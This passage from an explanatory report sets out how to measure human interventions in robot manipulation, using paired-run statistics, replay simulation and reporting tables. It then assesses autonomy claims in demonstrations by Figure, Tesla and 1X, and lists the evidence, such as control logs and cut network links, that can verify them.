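The difference could decide whether the arm meets the team's 1% limit. With the helper, the arm has one unsafe failure in 1,000 picks, so the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. Without the helper it would have nine, and the upper bound would be about 1.6%, which is over the limit.

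The observed rate still applies to a warehouse where the same worker always watches the arm just as closely. It no longer applies if the manager gives that worker ten arms to watch. If the worker then prevents only four of the eight collisions, the arm will have five unsafe failures per 1,000 picks instead of one, even though its policy and monitor have not changed.

There is also some evidence about which problems people notice. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (*Q-OIL*, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, and estimated the quality of each motion with a separately trained model. When people took over, the motions the robot was about to make were about as good as its motions at other times, but in the preceding steps it had stopped making progress or had lost some of it.

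A person who waits for the arm to stall will help when it keeps fumbling with a pouch, but may react too late when it swings one quickly towards a shelf. This is only a plausible extension of Teegavarapu and colleagues' result, because they did not measure harm and their participants had no real objects to protect. It suggests that a team should not treat a lack of intervention as evidence that the arm was safe.

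People's corrections were also imperfect. Teegavarapu and colleagues found them worse than the motions people make when they demonstrate a task from start to finish. The trained robot often eventually settled on a different, better motion for the same situation. Some of the packing arm's ten helped failures may therefore be picks it would have completed without help.

### Measuring what help adds

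Comparing helped and unhelped attempts in the same log gives a misleading measure of the effect of help, because people help with the hard ones. The solution is to run the same attempts with and without help. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Body and Soul* for RoboHarness-Zero, where the helper is an AI model. By the definition above, that helper is part of the robot and its actions are not interventions, but the same test works when the helper is a person.

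Shen and colleagues ran a robot in each of 200 simulated kitchen scenes twice from the same starting state, once with a policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 alone and once with GPT-6 Astra checking its progress. When the robot stalled or chose the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra first reworded the instruction. If that did not work, it could briefly take over the arm.

| | Succeeded with helper | Failed with helper | Total |
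|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone | 104 | 11 | 115 |
| Failed alone | 37 | 48 | 85 |
| Total | 141 | 59 | 200 |

The helper raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. Shen and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the increase. The test uses only the 48 scenes whose outcome changed, of which 37 went from failure to success and 11 from success to failure. If the helper made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1 in 4,500.

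Among the helped runs, the robot succeeded in 102 of the 104 in which the helper only watched and in 20 of the 65 in which the helper took over the arm. The lower success rate does not show that takeovers did harm, because the helper took over when the robot was already in trouble.

The test still does not prove that the helper's decisions caused all 37 gains, because a policy can fail once and succeed the next time. Shen and colleagues therefore ran the 200 scenes a third time without the helper, repeating the original instruction every eight seconds. The total barely changed, at 113 successes, but 17 scenes went from failure to success and 19 from success to failure. Fifteen of the helper's 37 gains also occurred in this run, so the other 22 probably depended on the helper. All 11 scenes that the helper seemed to have spoiled failed in this run as well, so those failures may also have been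 due to chance. The run with the helper succeeded in 30 scenes where the third run failed, and failed in two where the third run succeeded.

A single paired run therefore gives a fair estimate of the total effect. To learn which attempts succeeded because of the help, the packing team would have to repeat each one several times, as it does to identify needless stops.

Shen and colleagues also work out when help is worth having. If the robot alone succeeds in a share b of attempts, and the helper preserves a share r of those successes and rescues a share s of the failures, help breaks even when

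b(1 − r) = (1 − b)s.

The left side is the successes lost and the right side is the failures rescued. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has few failures to rescue, so at RoboHarness-Zero's rescue rate of 43.5%, the helper would have to preserve about 98% of the robot's successes to break even. Better robots therefore need more careful helpers, which may partly explain why the AI supervisors tested by Anthropic still lowered a policy's success rate overall.

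The formula does not include time. In the RoboHarness-Zero runs, waiting for the AI model's answers took 87% of the total running time. The helper improved the success rate, but it would have been a poor choice if performance had been measured in tasks per hour.

The team can use pouches of rice to test how often the packing arm would succeed without help. Whenever a worker presses the help button, the control software decides at random whether to let the worker in or let the arm continue. Suppose it refuses help 30 times, and the arm completes 12 of those picks anyway. If the same share applies to the 60 helped picks in the log, the arm would have completed 24 of them alone, and its unaided success rate is about 93.4%. Allowing for the small sample, the rate is between about 92% and 95%. This is narrower than the range of 91% to 97% that comes from counting all 60 helped picks as failures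 or all as successes.

The worker needs a second button that always stops the arm, for when it might damage something expensive. Those stops matter most for safety, so the team has to study them another way. Developers of driverless cars have simulated what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over, and counted the predicted collisions alongside the real ones.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show how to replay the moment of help for robot arms in simulation. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy each time the policy produced a new chunk of motions. They then ran the attempt forward several times from these points, either letting the policy continue or first using a fixed routine that freezes the arm, sets down anything it is holding and backs away.

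Of 66 failed attempts by OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 14 contained at least one point from which the policy had at least an even chance of finishing the task by itself. With the recovery routine as a second option, the number rose to 34. But the routine could also do harm. In a test where the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its motions, 50 of 51 failed attempts contained such a point if the policy continued by itself, but only 43 did if it used the routine first.

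Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping the robot and starting again saves time. Even an alarm that caught every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if it also interrupted more than about 2% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. This figure assumes that a reset takes as long as ten successful attempts, and it leaves out damage because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. It is a useful warning against stepping in too readily when the robot is handling a pouch of rice, but the limit would be much higher for cooking oil, where a failure could do more damage.

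The packing team could rebuild the eight near-collisions in a simulator and run each one forward 20 times without the worker's intervention. If the arm hits the shelf in 15 of the 20 runs, q for that intervention is about 0.75. The team should first check the simulator against a few real collisions staged with padded obstacles.

### A minimum reporting table

Research papers leave out much of the human help that robots receive. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a proposal from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, Ando gives the examples of an engineer who keeps restarting the robot and an operator who rewrites its instructions after it misinterprets them. Ando suggests that every paper include a short "deployment-evidence card" that gives the success rate without interventions, the number and type of interventions, and the time under remote control. The card would also list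 anything the researchers did not measure, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for a good result.

A similar table for a working robot could look like this.

| What to report | Entry for the packing arm |
|---|---|
| Attempts started, and any removed from the count | 1,000 started, none removed |
| Items sent to a person without an attempt | 100 glossy pouches |
| Completed | 910 without help, 50 with help |
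| Not completed | 30 without help, 10 with help |
| Interventions by form | No full remote control, 35 remote corrections, 15 remote choices, 10 on-site rescues |
| Operating time and time limit | 10 hours, 20 seconds per attempt |
| Human time | 30 minutes intervening, 70 minutes packing the other 140 items by hand, one worker watching throughout |
| Starting scenes | Items as delivered, nobody straightened them |
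| Harm | 1 unsafe failure, no unsafe successes |
| Interventions that probably prevented harm | 8, judged by two people from the video and force log |
| Not measured | Results without a worker watching, results on other shifts |

The table gives counts because a reader can calculate all six measures from them but cannot recover the counts from a percentage. The arm was under human control for only half an hour, yet it took up a worker's whole ten-hour day. If the warehouse wants that worker to look after several arms, it has to repeat the measurement under those conditions, because the numbers of rescues and unsafe failures may both change.

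## Checking claims that a robot worked without human help

The packing team can fill in that table because it runs the robot and keeps the logs. An outsider judging another company's robot usually has only a video and the company's claims. A robot that does well in the video may be working by itself, being steered remotely by a person, or repeating motions that an engineer programmed for that exact scene. These possibilities can look identical on screen, and each needs a different check.

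### Figure's package-sorting livestream

On 13 May 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure began livestreaming its robots sorting packages at its own site in California. The technology site Glitchwire reports that the roboticist Scott Walter had publicly challenged the company to show a robot working an eight-hour shift at human speed without intervention. Each robot had to find a package's barcode and place the package on a conveyor with the barcode facing down.

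Figure planned to run its robots for eight hours but continued for 200. In that time the robots handled 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. In a separate ten-hour contest, an intern beat a robot by 12,924 packages to 12,732.

Many viewers suspected people were steering the robots. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that one robot seemed to touch its head, which some viewers took as a sign that a remote operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied this in a television interview: "There's absolutely no teleoperation into this." He said the software ran entirely on the robots, and that a robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for packages (Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows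 no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026)).

The gesture is weak evidence for either side. An operator wearing a headset might make it, but so might a policy trained on recordings of such operators, because behavioural cloning copies a demonstrator's habits along with the useful motions. Anyone with the recording can check Adcock's explanation by counting how often the hand rises on a left turn.

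TechRadar's reporter doubted the headset theory and added that Figure had no reason to lie. The second point is a poor argument, because the company is worth about $40 billion and uses such demonstrations to win over customers and investors (Humanoid.guide, *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*).

The robots' speed is better evidence that people did not steer them throughout the contest. Remote operators would have had to stay within 2% of the intern's pace for ten hours while working through cameras and a radio link, which seems unlikely.

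Occasional help is much harder to detect. If an operator had spent ten seconds correcting one package in every 1,000, they would have made about 250 corrections in 200 hours but controlled the robot for only 42 minutes. Few viewers would have noticed. There is no evidence that this happened, but the video can't rule it out.

### What "zero failures" left out

Adcock reported no failures, but heise mentions that a robot dropped a package on the floor and that another package was placed wrongly on the belt. Both accounts can be true if "failure" meant a breakdown. OODA Loop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* supports that reading, since it reports that the stream was to continue until a robot physically broke down. The packing team would count a dropped package as a failed pick even if the robot kept running.

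Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, noticed other errors. According to Humanoid.guide's summary of a Business Insider report, she saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the conveyor. She found the length of the run impressive but thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for a logistics centre, where sorting involves many more steps.

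Adcock told Bloomberg that Figure was aiming for a 90% success rate in flipping packages for barcode scanning. If that goal covers every package, a robot that met it would have left about 25,000 of the 249,560 barcodes facing the wrong way. Rivière and Denain's interviewees reported far higher reliability for commercial warehouse picking.

The stream also provided little evidence of how well the system handled unfamiliar packages. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop, so the same packages kept coming back. The quarter of a million attempts may have involved only a few different packages, and nobody outside Figure could tell how many there were.

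Some of the robots' difficulties may not have counted as failures. Glitchwire quotes Adcock as saying that if a robot gets stuck or "the AI policy goes out of distribution", the software triggers an automatic reset. That would make Helix 02, the model controlling the robots, a rare public example of a runtime monitor operating over many days. An automatic reset is not a human intervention, but the number of resets would show how often this happened. Figure itself treats resets as worth mentioning, since its *Introducing Helix 02* advertises a four-minute dishwasher task as having "no resets and no human intervention".

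Off-camera maintenance is a bigger gap. Adcock said that a robot with a hardware or software fault could walk away for maintenance while another took over. A battery lasts about four hours, so 200 hours would have needed roughly 50 changes of robot even without faults. A group of robots therefore set the unbroken record, and none of them worked for the full eight days. If a technician restarted a robot off camera, the packing team would record an intervention, but the stream would show only a fresh robot arriving.

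Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, notes that all these results come from Figure's own livestream, not an independent audit. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the rival robot maker Agility Robotics, was unimpressed, saying "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," in reference to robots working for paying customers.

### A stricter test with a lower score

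In September 2026, Figure published a test that is more useful to a buyer, although the robot failed in almost half of its attempts. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots put away toys, fold towels and make beds. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the test's rules and counts.

| Task | What counted as success | Successes |
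|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 |
| Towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 |
| Bed | Both pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 |

Figure's policy succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Partly finished work earned no credit, and if a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and used one fixed version of the policy per task. It kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for these tasks, using an AI model to search for overlaps and staff to recheck the results. The same policy without Figure's pretraining on recordings of human behaviour succeeded in only 35 of 420 attempts. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means that the judges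 did not know which policy they were scoring.

This test still has gaps. Figure chose the objects and ran the evaluation itself. Its rule covers interventions "necessary for safety", so it is unclear how the company would have scored a remote hint to a robot that was merely stuck.

Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video of the robots working in the homes, but it doesn't establish whether they worked without human help. All 420 attempts would fit only if they averaged about 34 seconds each, and the robot had up to a minute for every toy. Unless Figure sped the video up a great deal, it must show only a selection of the attempts.

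### Tesla's Optimus: what is confirmed and what is inferred

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at an event near Los Angeles. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it, and the head of Tesla's Optimus team later acknowledged some human assistance. How much of each conversation and motion people controlled remains unconfirmed.

A short video from December 2025 shows an Optimus robot at a Tesla event in Miami knocking over some water bottles, lifting both hands to its head as if taking off a headset, and falling backwards. Many viewers concluded that a remote operator had removed the headset while still connected to the robot. This inference is stronger than the one about Figure's robots, because the gesture had no obvious use in the task and the robot fell immediately afterwards. But the video does not show an operator, so the explanation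 remains a guess.

In November 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that most demonstrations of humanoid robots were staged and used preprogrammed motions. He said that a robot told to pick up an apple, for example, would fail if somebody moved the table. Müller, in *Figure AI*, found this slightly ironic given Tesla's own past demonstrations. Five days later, Adcock posted a video in which a Figure robot picks up an apple and puts it down, somebody moves the table, and the robot picks the apple up again.

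Müller points out that Musk had not said whether the table should move while the robot was reaching. The fall in every policy's success rate in LIBERO-MAX suggests that this would be a harder test. Either version would expose a robot that replays fixed motions, but not one under remote control, because a human operator can see that the table has moved and reach for the apple in its new place.

### Remote operation in the open

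1X says on its website that its home robot, NEO, works autonomously by default, but that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely through a chore it hasn't learned. When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building" (Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026)).

1X's launch video showed its robot NEO working both with and without human help. Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer, observed that the company had labelled two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO got the door and put away dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that every action shown as AI was autonomous, and that the company had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

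A robot in someone's home will encounter things its policy wasn't trained to handle, and a remote operator who can take over may prevent damage the policy would have caused. The chief executive of Zeroth, another robot maker, has said that remote operation in the home will be necessary for safety. Recordings of the operator's corrections can also become training data. Shared control can greatly raise a policy's success rate, as it did in the SAPS experiment, so a company that refused all remote help might be selling a worse and more dangerous robot.

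Remote human help is a problem when a company doesn't disclose it. People with a robot at home need to know that a stranger may be looking through its cameras, and warehouse managers need to know how many operators they are paying for. Both need to know what the robot will do if the connection fails.

Robot makers still disclose this inconsistently. In October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos by six robot makers for a statement that the robot was working by itself. Three videos, all by Figure, had one. Another was partly labelled, five had no label, and Token Runner couldn't check the last. A missing label doesn't prove that the robot was remotely controlled. A label is only the maker's claim, but it gives critics a definite statement to test.

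### Competitions that score remote control

Organisers of robot competitions have had to decide how heavily to penalise human help. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015, allowed remote control but made it difficult. In the finals, the organisers repeatedly interrupted the main data link while the robots worked indoors, so a robot that could carry on by itself lost less time. A team that had to help its robot up after a fall received a ten-minute penalty.

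Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots penalises remote control. In 2025, the organisers added time when a team swapped in a replacement robot, a rule that would have heavily penalised Figure's changes of robot. In 2026, they also multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. A remotely controlled robot built by the electronics company Honor finished first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but its adjusted time was about 58 minutes, so the title went to an autonomous Honor robot that had taken 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

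A multiplier is a crude measure of human help because it is the same whether an operator steers every step or corrects a single turn. It makes teams declare how they control their robots and gives them a reason to reduce human help. It also gives them a reason to hide that help, so the organisers need a way to check.

### What evidence to ask for

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about human help.

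| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete control logs | Remote steering, brief corrections and remote choices | Help by hand, and altered logs |
| A cut network link | Remote control while the link is down | Help by hand, and remote help at other times |
| An independent observer on site | Help by hand and off-camera repairs | Remote control |
| Unedited video and a written definition of intervention | Deleted attempts and rescues on camera | Remote control, and anything off camera |
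| Objects chosen by the tester | Motions prepared for particular objects | Every form of human help |

A useful control log records whether each motion command came from the policy, a person or the safety controller. It also has to include every message the robot received, because a log of motions alone would miss choices a person made remotely. The log should cover every robot in the group, including its time in maintenance.

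An auditor can test a log by running the saved policy again on the recorded images, joint readings and any random noise the policy used. If the recomputed motions closely match the robot's actual motions, the policy probably produced them. If they differ for several seconds, somebody has to explain why. A supplier that doesn't want to publish its logs or policy can let an auditor do this check under a confidentiality agreement.

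Figure says that its software runs on the robot, so its robots should be able to keep sorting with their radios disconnected. Showing this on camera would have answered most of the suspicion about remote control, but the test has to last long enough to reveal a robot that only occasionally needs help. At the livestream's pace of about 1,250 packages an hour, a robot that needed help with one package in 1,000 would have a 29% chance of getting through an hour without any. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 3,000 packages, or two hours and 24 minutes.

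Testers should keep a wired emergency stop, because cutting the link may disable a wireless one. This test won't work for robots whose policy runs in a distant data centre, so the logs matter more for them.

An observer on site can follow a robot that leaves for maintenance and see whether a technician restarts it. A customer can also be a useful witness, even without a formal test. Del Rey (2025) reported in Fortune that BMW's spokesman described a single Figure robot working outside production hours at a car plant, whereas Adcock had spoken of a fleet. The deployment was real, and by May 2026, according to Glitchwire, Figure's robots had helped to move more than 90,000 parts at the plant. But in early 2025 the two descriptions would have led a buyer to very different conclusions about its scale.

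Figure's livestream was a strong example of unedited video, because the company could not edit out a dropped package that thousands of people had just watched fall. However, Figure did not publish a definition beforehand of what counted as a failure or an intervention.

**The tester's own objects.** This test comes last because a remote operator could handle the objects too. It may still matter most to the packing team, which wants to know how an arm copes with the glossy pouches from the team's own supplier. Hurst warns in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a human dancer could. People may similarly assume that a robot that sorts the same parcels for eight days can sort any parcel.

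Suppose a supplier offers the packing team a second arm and claims that the arm has packed 10,000 items without human help. The team could collect four of the five kinds of evidence in one day at the supplier's site. It would bring its own rice-filled pouches, agree on a written definition of intervention and film the whole session. One member would stand behind the cell, and the supplier would unplug the network cable. The team would still need the logs to check the original 10,000 picks.

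If the supplier says the arm needs the network because an operator occasionally helps, that is no reason to reject the arm. The team should ask for the number of interventions and still unplug the network cable while the arm is holding a pouch and everybody is outside the cell. The team needs to see whether the arm makes a safe stop, because the connection will eventually fail in the warehouse.
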